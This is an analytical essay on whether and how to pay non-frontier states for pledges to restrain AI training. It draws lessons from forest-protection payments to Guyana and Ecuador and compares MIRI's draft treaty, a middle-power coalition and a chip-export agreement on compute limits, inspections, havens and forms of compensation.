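Guyana's government had an interest in reporting low deforestation, so its figures are not conclusive. Even so, El Niño seems a better explanation for a brief jump than the end of the payments. The before-and-after comparison is also less clear because Norway extended the partnership beyond 2015, with some of the money still to come, and Guyana had its first change of government in 23 years in 2015.

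If the official figures are right, the payments look less necessary, because deforestation stayed low without them. But gold had become cheaper since 2012, and Guyana had kept its new monitoring system. The study is fairly good evidence that the deal slowed deforestation while gold was expensive, but only weak evidence that deforestation surged when the money stopped.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

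Ecuador had much more to give up. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered never to extract about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return, he asked other countries for $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Ecuador already depended on oil exports, so drilling was a real prospect.

The price may have been reasonable. Ecuador estimated that burning the oil would release about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it was asking for about $9 a tonne. That is less than Norway paid Guyana for each additional tonne, if Roopsind and colleagues are right. But other oil producers would probably have replaced some of the missing barrels, so each tonne actually avoided would have cost more than $9.

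By August 2013 Ecuador had received only about $13 million. Correa abandoned the plan, and drilling began in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 per cent of those who chose yes or no voted to stop the drilling, which was much of the restraint that foreign governments had declined to pay for. In 2024 the government said that closing the field would take until 2029.

Donors had several reasons for caution. Ecuador wanted money now for a promise that every future government would have to keep. It offered certificates promising contributors a refund if it drilled, but they would have had to collect from a state that had just broken its promise. Germany, an early supporter, backed away after its development minister objected to paying a country for not doing something and worried about the precedent. Correa's government also planned to drill if the money did not arrive, which made the offer credible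 but also made it look like a threat.

Norway took much less risk in Guyana because it could stop paying after a bad year, but it also bought much less restraint, since each payment covered only one year.

### Who decides what would have happened

Norway and Guyana negotiated the baseline, and neither had much reason to insist on a low one, because Guyana wanted the money and Norway wanted a successful example for other countries to copy.

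The consulting firm McKinsey had proposed a much higher baseline for Guyana, which assumed that all available forest outside protected areas and indigenous land would be cleared. Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018) call this an extreme case that could amount to environmental blackmail in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*. They found that several common methods predicted increases in deforestation that were unlikely to happen. Forecasts based on the causes of deforestation were more cautious but depended on the gold price, which nobody can predict reliably.

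In 2015, Guyana proposed to the UN a baseline of 46.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, although its forests had emitted an average of 9.4 million a year from 2001 to 2012. The proposal included emissions from planned roads and dams, so it had some basis. But a government has an incentive to overstate its plans if someone will pay it to drop them. Outside experts can check the data, as they did for a newer Guyanese baseline in UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level*, but they cannot observe the roads that a government would have built without the payments.

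The same problem would arise if a sponsor offered money for restraint on AI. A government could publish an ambitious plan for a national model mainly to be paid for cancelling it. Signed chip contracts would be better evidence of its intentions than a strategy document, especially if they predated the offer.

### Paying only the states most likely to misbehave

A sponsor could try to avoid waste by paying only countries with a high risk of deforestation. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* supports this on grounds of efficiency. It compared 40 forest projects in nine countries with similar land outside them and found that deforestation was 47 per cent lower in the projects over the first five years. The reductions were small in absolute terms but larger where deforestation was high, since there was more to prevent.

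Countries with little deforestation object that this rewards the wrong governments. A country that cleared its forest quickly would earn money by slowing down, while Guyana would get nothing for having left its forest alone. Guyana could qualify by clearing more first. A sponsor can reduce that temptation by basing payments on years before anyone knew about the scheme, but governments that expect another scheme later may still put off protecting their forests. The money would also still go to countries that cleared their forests in the past.

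Paying every country equally would be fairer but expensive. da Fonseca and colleagues calculated the cost of preventive credits at $10 a tonne. If the baseline for countries with little deforestation were a third of the global average rate, seven countries would qualify and receive a total of $365 million a year. If it were the full global average, 11 countries would receive $1.8 billion. A lower baseline reduces the cost of rewarding restraint that would have happened anyway, while still giving some low-risk countries a payment they could lose.

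If a sponsor paid South Korea to drop its national AI model programme and offered the Democratic Republic of the Congo nothing, its money would go where there was a programme to stop. But the payment would also give governments with some money and a few engineers a reason to start programmes, since they could then be paid to drop them.

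## What draft AI agreements would ask of non-frontier states

No sponsor has offered South Korea or the Democratic Republic of the Congo money for a restraint pledge, but researchers have outlined possible agreements. Three of their proposals describe what a state outside the frontier would have to do and what it would get in return.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and report any run above 10^22 before it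 starts. They would also ban *post-training*, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, so that developers could not get round the main limit by starting from an existing model. Some research into better training methods and chips would also be banned.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, as its first and perhaps only members. Other states would join as ordinary parties. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each would have to find every chip cluster on its territory that is more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and let inspectors monitor how its owners used it. The checks would be lighter for less capable states, since a state with no such cluster would have very little to declare.

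In return, members could own AI chips and buy more. The agreement's technical agency would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else.

The draft would also let members impose sanctions on any country, member or not, that seemed to be building superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as a provocation. For a government with no chips, this may be the most serious commitment in the text, because it would be agreeing in advance to stand aside if a superpower struck a neighbour.

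### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

MIRI's draft can't begin until Washington and Beijing agree. A separate proposal for middle powers is designed to start without them. According to the proposal, a middle power has no good options in a race to superintelligence. It can't win, and it can't stop the leaders on its own, so it may end up allying with one of them and hoping the winner respects its sovereignty.

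Under this proposal, a group of middle powers would adopt training limits and inspections like those in the MIRI draft, then use trade to draw in other states. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and eventually by cutting it off economically. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The joint response is meant to stop a superpower from punishing members one at a time.

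The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The population condition gives some weight to states that have no AI industry. It requires about 1.6 billion people, more than twice the combined population of the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has no chips to withhold, but its signature would add more than 100 million people to the total.

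But a country that could never have trained a frontier model would still lose some access to other countries' models by signing. As long as the United States and China stayed out, members would have to restrict imports of American and Chinese AI services, which include nearly all the good ones. Of the three proposals, this one would require the most of a state with no AI industry.

### Chips in exchange for regulation

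Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards, just as nuclear exporters expect their customers to accept IAEA safeguards.

Belfield would build the system in four phases. Manufacturers would first give each advanced chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. Suppliers would then track chips from owner to owner and accept random audits. Chips made later would have built-in security features, such as a way to check their location. Members would wait until the last phase to withhold chips from countries that had not joined the agency.

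Under this agreement, a government would promise to supervise very large training runs and know where its chips were. The agreement would not ban frontier training, so it contains no restraint pledge in the strict sense. Belfield points out that only a few participants are essential, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most other governments would join as customers. Threatening to cut off their chip supply could work quickly, since chips go out of date within a few years and are hard to stockpile.

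| | MIRI draft | Middle-power coalition | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The United States and China | States with 20% of world GDP and population | The United States and its chip-making allies |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Could adopt MIRI's limits | None, but regulators oversee the largest runs |
| Main duties of a non-frontier member | Declare chips, admit inspectors, sell no chips to outsiders | The same, plus restrict AI imports and join in sanctions | Regulate large runs and track chips |
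| Main benefit | May own and buy AI chips | Shared protection against retaliation | May buy advanced chips |
| Treatment of outsiders | No chips, and possibly sanctions or force | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation and possibly force | No advanced chips |

### How the limit sets the price

The cost of a restraint pledge depends mostly on the number written into it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. In a real training run, chips spend part of the time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. MIRI's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP then works out as follows:

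1. A thousand chips perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second.
2. Dividing 10^24 by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds.
3. That is 29 days.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost around $31 million. The run would take 12 days under their more optimistic assumptions about chip efficiency.

A frontier training run is far larger. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The same thousand chips would need 79 years to perform that many calculations.

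| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 1,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's reporting limit | 7 hours | 10 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban | 29 days | 1,000 |
| 10^26 | Upper figure for most Claude models released in 2026 | 8 years | 100,000 |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra | 79 years | 1 million |

The figure for Claude comes from *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes Anthropic. It includes post-training, though according to a reply to the post, the largest Claude models may have used more. If the figure is right, some states are closer to the frontier in computing power than the Astra figure suggests. Noetra's planned cluster in Japan could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, but Noetra would still lack Anthropic's methods, data and experience from years of failed experiments.

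For now, nearly every government outside the United States and China could pledge to stay under a limit of 10^26 FLOP without giving anything up. Epoch AI knew of no model above that limit before February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Noetra's cluster could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this lower limit by mid-2025. Under it, South Korea would have to abandon much of what its national programme is for. Even the Congolese government could probably find $31 million, although it would also need engineers and a reliable power supply.

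The lower limits would affect more people. A thousand chips can reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in three days, so a government might break the rules just by heavily training a freely available model in its national language. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares a cluster of 16 H100s to what a well-funded university laboratory has. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that laboratory could reach the reporting limit in about a week. To go beyond it, the university would have to hand over its training code, give the agency access to its data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

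MIRI chose low limits partly to allow for better software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A later MIRI post suggests that developers who are catching up with an existing model may improve their efficiency 60-fold a year, which would cut that time to just over a year. The restrictions on research are meant to slow these improvements, but nobody knows how well they would work.

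If the limits failed, the agency could lower them. Its director-general could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from the United States and China. Other members would have no vote. This would avoid the delays the IAEA had in revising its small quantities protocol, but a state could sign a pledge that did not restrict anything it was doing and find itself heavily restricted a few years later.

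### Hosting, resale and inspections

A non-frontier state could help enforce an agreement even if it didn't want to train anything itself. Under MIRI's draft, each member must stop anyone in its jurisdiction from breaking the training limits. As a member, Malaysia would have to keep American and Chinese companies from running banned training in their Johor data centres. It would also have to update a register of its large clusters every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The monitoring would also cover foreigners who rented the chips over the internet, including those from countries outside the agreement.

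Members would also control the resale of chips. A government would give the agency 14 days' notice before chips moved, even within the country, and wait for its approval. These controls would matter much more with a low compute limit than with a high one. At the 2025 price, the $3 billion of chips that smugglers may have moved through Malaysia would amount to about 96,000 H100s, enough for 96 clusters that could each perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Together, the clusters would need more than nine months to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

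Small clusters are also the ones that other countries most need a local government's help to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, because of their size and power consumption. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A thousand chips are enough to break the ban, but finding them may take sales records, customs officers and technicians who are willing to talk. The local government can use all of these much more easily than other countries can replace them with satellites.

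Members would also have to admit inspectors, opening a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year. Any member could request an inspection, but it would go ahead only if the United States and China both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether states would accept the level of monitoring that an agreement requires, and identifies some of the same obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Congo would have little to fear from inspectors, but Malaysia might lose tenants who did not want foreign officials near their machines.

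### Why a few havens could matter

If 190 countries ban large training runs and three don't, a company that wants to continue can move to one of the three. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The comparison suggests that the fewer havens are left, the more a company might pay to use one. This is a reason to ask governments for the promise early, because a government that gives up no revenue by promising when nobody wants to train on its territory could give up a lot once most other countries have signed.

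MIRI describes several ways in which outsiders could weaken an agreement without building superintelligence themselves:

- A member could secretly move its banned research to a country that nobody monitors.
- The number of people who can advance frontier AI is small, so a few who emigrated could make a large difference.
- Companies outside would avoid the cost of compliance and could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their own governments against joining.
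- Members would have to keep watch on every country outside, and the expense would weigh most on small members.

A haven could also cause members to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country that was well behind, stayed outside the agreement and then acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Members might want to withdraw before it caught up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. MIRI's draft requires 12 months and would make a departing state remove or disable its large clusters before leaving, so that it could not use its time as a member to prepare a banned run. A state with no such clusters would have nothing to remove or disable, so it could leave as easily as it had joined.

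Finke assumes a limit close to the size of a current frontier run, so the haven would need a very large new building. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the haven would need only a thousand chips, which could go into an existing building. Roughly 3 million H100-equivalents are probably already outside the United States and China.

MIRI would deal with havens mainly by keeping chips away from them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine that TSMC needs. A coalition that included these companies' governments could stop new deliveries, and the chips already in a haven would wear out or become obsolete. This seems a plausible way to stop a haven from growing, but it wouldn't do much about a country that already had a thousand chips when the agreement began. MIRI would fall back on sanctions, sabotage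 and force.

### Would the superpowers decide the outcome anyway?

If the United States and China keep training larger models, a pledge from Congo or South Korea will not slow them. Scher and colleagues accept that the two governments come first and that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to stop. But they argue that the superpowers could not stop for long by themselves. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would probably last a couple of years before a developer somewhere else did.

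On those figures, promises from other states would matter little until the United States and China had acted, but would matter a great deal within about two years after that. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once the two superpowers lead, persuaded by the risk, access to chips or, if necessary, sanctions. If they are right, collecting signatures now would mainly save time later. Early signatures would matter more if superpower pressure took longer to work than the two years available.

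The middle-power proposal's answer is that other countries can change what the superpowers do. Some certainly have leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory that AI chips need. Congo's cobalt is also an input, but much earlier in the supply chain.

Critics of the proposal argue that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. They also argue that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was only a few years away might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. One of the drafters conceded that the first version had not dealt with pressure on individual members and suggested heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but they would also make governments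 more reluctant to join. The drafter's more basic answer was that the plan works only if leaders believe superintelligence would end their country's independence even if all went well, a belief few leaders have expressed.

Forethought, a research organisation, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same leverage. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China. A Dutch government that took this advice would offer Washington ASML's machines as part of a deal, so it could hardly threaten to withhold them at the same time.

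### Would poorer states lock in their own dependence?

A country that promises never to train large models will go on buying AI from someone else. Belfield acknowledges that critics could object to the Secure Chips Agreement, as they do to the NPT, because it unfairly divides states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from states that are not. He expects that large chip importers with weak regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent it. He replies that American export controls already shape the whole market and are unlikely to go away, so an agreement would at least give countries restricted by them a way to qualify for chips. This argument is fair for countries that cannot buy chips today but less persuasive for those that can.

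MIRI's draft is more equal than the NPT in one important respect, because the United States and China would face the same training limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their plan's drawbacks. People everywhere could keep using existing models, and the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine. Poor countries would still be behind, but the gap would stop growing, whereas without an agreement it will keep widening.

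The United States and China would have much more control than the other members. They could amend the agreement by themselves, and their amendments would bind everyone else. They could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide. A member would need both countries' consent to import chip-making machines, and they would consider how likely it was to withdraw. Scher and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a country might join, build up an industry and leave, and that a factory can make chips for many years while a chip lasts only a few. But a government that hopes to move from hosting chips to making them would in effect need the two leading powers' permission to compete.

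An earlier draft sets the same limits but distributes power differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published alongside a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives every member a vote on policy and the budget. Ten of the 15 seats on its council are elected, and most decisions need only a majority. All members would pay for the agency, on a scale based on their UN contributions, while in MIRI's later draft only the council members pay. A poor country would therefore get a say in exchange for a fairly small bill. The superpowers would lose their veto, which could make them less likely to join.

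In its post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI recommends giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and offering lower-income countries technical assistance and help with costs. These measures would partly answer the complaint about dependence. But MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles mentions no duty to provide any of them, so a government that signed the draft as it stands would be relying on the goodwill of richer members.

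## Should restraint pledges be paid for, and how?

A government that doesn't want to rely on the goodwill of richer members could ask for payment before it signs. The sponsor, which might be a superpower, a group of rich states or an international fund, would then need to estimate what the promise is worth to other countries, because it should pay no more than that. The government should accept no less than what its country loses by signing.

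### A rough estimate of a pledge's value

A sponsor can estimate the value of a pledge by multiplying four numbers:

1. The chance that the state becomes able to exceed the training limit while the pledge lasts.
2. The chance that, once able, it would do so or let a company do so if it had not signed.
3. The share of that risk that the pledge removes.
4. The harm that other countries avoid if the training run doesn't happen.

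Suppose two invented states, Upland and Harbour, are each considering a ten-year pledge with inspections and a limit close to the size of today's largest training runs. Upland is poor and has no large data centres or plans for any. Harbour hosts several large data centres that foreign companies own. Suppose also that a forbidden run has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

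| Illustrative input | Upland | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming capable within ten years | 1% | 60% |
| Chance that it would then train or allow training | 5% | 25% |
| Share of that risk the pledge removes | 20% | 40% |
| Expected harm from a forbidden run | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| **Value of the pledge to others** | **$1 million** | **$600 million** |

Harbour's pledge is worth 600 times as much as Upland's, mostly because Harbour is more likely to become capable, which accounts for a factor of 60. Its greater willingness to train accounts for a factor of five, and the greater effectiveness of its pledge for a factor of two. The estimate of harm is much less certain. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which would put the value of Upland's pledge anywhere between $10,000 and $100 million. But an error in that estimate changes both values in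 the same proportion, so a sponsor can tell that Harbour's pledge is worth more without knowing how dangerous a forbidden run would be.

A lower limit makes a poor country more likely to become capable of exceeding it, but doesn't necessarily make the country's pledge more valuable. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand chips can reach in a month, Upland's chance of becoming capable might be 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Its pledge would then be worth $30 million if nothing else changed. But a run just above that limit is much less dangerous today than a frontier run, so the expected harm would fall too, perhaps by more than a factor of 30.

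A sponsor can change the share of the risk that the pledge removes more easily than it can change the other three inputs. If Harbour's signature without inspections would remove only 5 per cent of the risk, the pledge alone would be worth $75 million, and inspections would add the other $525 million.

The value of Harbour's pledge also depends on what other countries do. If there is an even chance that a company turned away by Harbour would train the same model elsewhere, the pledge is worth only $300 million. Its value rises as other havens close, so some governments might delay signing in the hope of a better price.

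Whether a deal is possible also depends on what Harbour would lose. Suppose it expects to lose $400 million in fees and taxes over the ten years. Any payment between $400 million and $600 million would leave both sides better off, ignoring the cost of the inspections. Without inspections, no price would suit both, because Harbour would want at least $400 million for a promise worth $75 million.

### Four grounds for payment

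The most obvious reason to pay a state is to compensate it for what it gives up. Harbour would lose tenants, and South Korea could lose much of a programme it is already paying for. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government tempted to compete may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky, winner-takes-all race, if the leading states credibly promise to share money and useful technology. Upland isn't tempted to compete, so it gives up only the option of changing its mind. That option is worth very little, because Upland has a one-in-100 chance of ever being able to use it.

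Compliance, however, costs money even for a state with nothing to give up. Someone has to keep the chip register, receive the inspectors and check shipments at the port. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its allies whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The shared benefits are partly meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the founding members could do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most, so that small countries would pay less when they joined.

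Paying Harbour's compliance costs makes sense because most of its pledge's value comes from inspections. The case is weaker for Upland. If it hired a few officials to look for chips for $200,000 a year, it would spend $2 million over ten years to carry out a promise worth $1 million. It would avoid this waste if checks began only once there was something to inspect.

A sponsor might also pay for a vote, or for the legitimacy that a long list of members gives an agreement. The value of a vote depends on the rules. A populous state with no chips could help the middle-power coalition reach its population threshold. Under MIRI's latest draft, ordinary members have no vote on the limits, so a sponsor would be paying mainly for the appearance of broad support. O'Keefe wants benefit-sharing to make the agreement more legitimate, but a signature that everyone knows was bought probably adds less legitimacy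 than one given freely.

The remaining ground for payment is fairness, since people in Upland would suffer from an AI disaster they had no part in causing. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) makes this point about several global threats, whose unintended consequences "often impact those who do not have access or control over such technologies". It also calls for benefit-sharing as part of a response to the AI race. Dennis and colleagues add that misuse of AI could do more harm in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to prevent or recover from it.

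This argument is strongest for the states that give up nothing, but Upland bears the risk whether or not it signs. If richer countries owe it something for that risk, they owe it even if Upland refuses to sign. The "1% AI" scheme that Belfield describes, a French proposal to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries, could serve this purpose if it required no promise about training. It would also pay for one of the inputs that a pledge might restrict.

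If a state gives up nothing, the only reasons to pay for its pledge are compliance costs and the value of its vote. Fairness is a separate reason to help the state.

### The case against paying

Critics could argue that most of the money would be wasted. By the estimate above, even a $10 million payment to Upland would be ten times what its promise is worth. The benefits might also have reached those countries without a deal, and a sponsor that pays for access companies would have sold cheaply anyway buys very little restraint. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes resources that spread passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Dennis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025.

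Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power if they expect the United States to pay them for slowing down. Harbour, for example, could double the apparent value of its pledge from $600 million to $1.2 billion by announcing a national programme and convincing the sponsor that its chance of training was 50 per cent instead of 25 per cent. The incentive to exaggerate is the same as with Guyana's forest baseline. A similar threat from Upland would not be believable, so the problem mostly concerns states that could plausibly start a programme.

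Other governments may then demand the same terms. If Harbour and 150 other countries each received $500 million, the total would exceed $75 billion. Justen expects that selective sharing could upset states that feel they have not had a fair share. Nobody has agreed on what a fair share would be, and Dennis and colleagues leave open whether to give every country the same amount, base the amount on population, or give the poorest countries more.

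These objections are strong against a flat fee for signing but much weaker against paying for work that inspectors can verify. A government can't raise its compliance bill by threatening to build a model, and a country with no data centres can't claim the cost of inspecting them. Compensating states for lost opportunities is still risky, even if the sponsor counts only contracts signed before it announced the scheme.

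A sponsor could instead penalize states that stay outside, as MIRI's draft would by denying them chips. That costs the sponsor less, but Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could introduce new trade controls and then offer to ease them in return for an agreement. Upland would then get back only what it had before the controls. The sponsor might collect many signatures this way, but they would do little for the agreement's legitimacy.

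### Choosing a form of payment

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefits the leading states could share: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits. They suggest a share in governance as another possibility. The sponsor of a restraint pledge has to consider whether it could stop the benefit after a breach and whether the benefit could help the state build what it has renounced.

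| Form of payment | What a sponsor can do after a breach | Could it help build the renounced capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Stop future instalments | Yes, it can buy chips and hire engineers |
| Online access to models | Switch it off at once | A little, if the state trains its own models on the outputs |
| Downloadable models | Withhold later versions | Yes, as a starting point for further training |
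| Rented computing power | Switch it off at once | Yes, unless the provider restricts its use |
| Chips | Stop further deliveries | Yes |
| Safety expertise | Stop further courses and visits | Partly, depending on what people learn |
| A seat in decisions | Suspend it, if the rules allow | No, unless it gives access to technical secrets |

Cash is the most useful form for many recipients, since a poor country may need power lines more than it needs AI. But a government could take nine annual payments and break its promise in the tenth year. Justen suggests *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds money or other assets that a state loses if it breaks the agreement. The sponsor could deposit Harbour's payments in such an account and release most of them at the end. This would be safer than Ecuador's offer to refund its contributors, because the money would be out of the government's reach.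 It would also give Harbour less reason to worry that the sponsor might stop paying, a reasonable concern given that only five of 31 rich countries met the UN target for foreign aid in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Someone would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

Online access to models is much easier to withdraw. A sponsor could also limit it by offering older models, restricting how fast they run or monitoring how people use them. This control gives the recipient a reason to be suspicious, and Justen argues that benefits that are easy to revoke require more trust. After the American export controls of June 2026 cut allied countries off from Anthropic's best models, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

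Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make even its European allies pay for their own system. A sponsor that threatens to cut off access to its models might similarly push a nervous government towards building its own, which the pledge was meant to prevent. Clear rules on when the sponsor may suspend access, and an independent body to apply them, would probably help.

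Wide access could also cost far more than a pledge is worth. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month, or roughly 17 per cent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. At that price, giving a million people in Upland that much use would cost $216 million a year. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, but even a hundredth of that sum would be more than Upland's promise is worth. Providing access could still be a good use of aid money.

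Chips are the riskiest form of payment. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. If a large gift of chips raised Upland's chance of becoming capable of building frontier AI from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, its pledge would seem ten times as valuable, but only because the sponsor had raised the risk. Rented computing is safer because the provider can cut it off, or let customers run existing models but not train large new ones. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' work to check that they are keeping to such limits. Controls built into the chips might eventually serve the same purpose, though they need much more research.

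Safety expertise cannot be taken back once people have learned it, and some kinds are closer to the renounced capability than others. Brown and Kaplow's finding about help with the nuclear fuel cycle suggests caution here. Teaching customs officers to recognise AI chips brings them no closer to training a model, but engineers who learn to test frontier models may pick up skills that a national programme could use. The recipient also risks losing its new experts. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

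O'Keefe lists help with adapting models to local needs as a possible benefit. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an existing model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Such help could be more useful to Upland than a visit from safety experts. The sponsor would only have to keep it within any limit on post-training.

Giving a state a seat in decisions costs the sponsor little money and does not help the state train a model. Many governments lack such a seat. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI agreements and declarations made outside the UN, in which 118 countries had no part. Justen distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. An invitation to suggest safety tests for new models is a benefit, but a veto over their release would be power. The United States might offer the invitation readily, so governments may not think it worth much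 in exchange for a pledge. A real vote would be worth more to them and would also address some of the complaints about dependence that MIRI's draft is open to.

### Free models and help without conditions

A sponsor's offer of model access is worth less to a government that can download a good model for free, without promising anything in return. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says one benefit of releasing models openly is that people in developing regions can study and adapt systems they could not have built.

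The value of the sponsor's offer depends on how much better its best model is than the best free one. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies now release many of the strongest free models. For most schools and ministries, a seven-month lead probably isn't worth a treaty. It matters more for defence against hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test of Kimi K3, a free model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A government worried about such attacks might value access to the best models for its own defence, at least until the free ones caught up.

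Free models also weaken the threat of cutting a country off after a breach. Once a government has a copy of a model, no foreign state can switch that copy off, though the government may have to do without later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict future releases, and that in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese models. They advise governments to keep copies of the models they have lawfully obtained and the means to run them. A government that took this advice would have much less to lose by breaking a pledge.

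Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered AI chips. Many governments can therefore run only smaller models at home or must send their data abroad. A sponsor could offer them reliable computing power for running free models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building this capacity domestically would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100s at the 2025 price, enough to reach MIRI's training limit in just over a week. Under a low limit, the sponsor would have to rent the capacity out or inspect how the recipient used it.

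Unconditional aid creates a similar difficulty. O'Keefe expects a US-led agreement to compete with Chinese technological aid that carries fewer demands, and the World AI Cooperation Organization could also become a source of such aid. The United States has also offered AI assistance to win partners and customers. In 2024 it launched a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) argue that AI governance still lacks systematic mechanisms and that billions of people risk missing out on the technology's benefits. Unconditional aid may reach some of them sooner than a deal over training limits would.

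A state can often accept both kinds of offer. If Shanghai already provides Upland with a good model, access to a second one from Washington is a poor inducement, but cash or a new power line would still be useful. The sponsor could try to protect its offer by asking Upland to refuse Chinese help, much as the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology. But Upland would be giving up something valuable, and could reasonably ask for compensation even though it was never going to train a frontier model.
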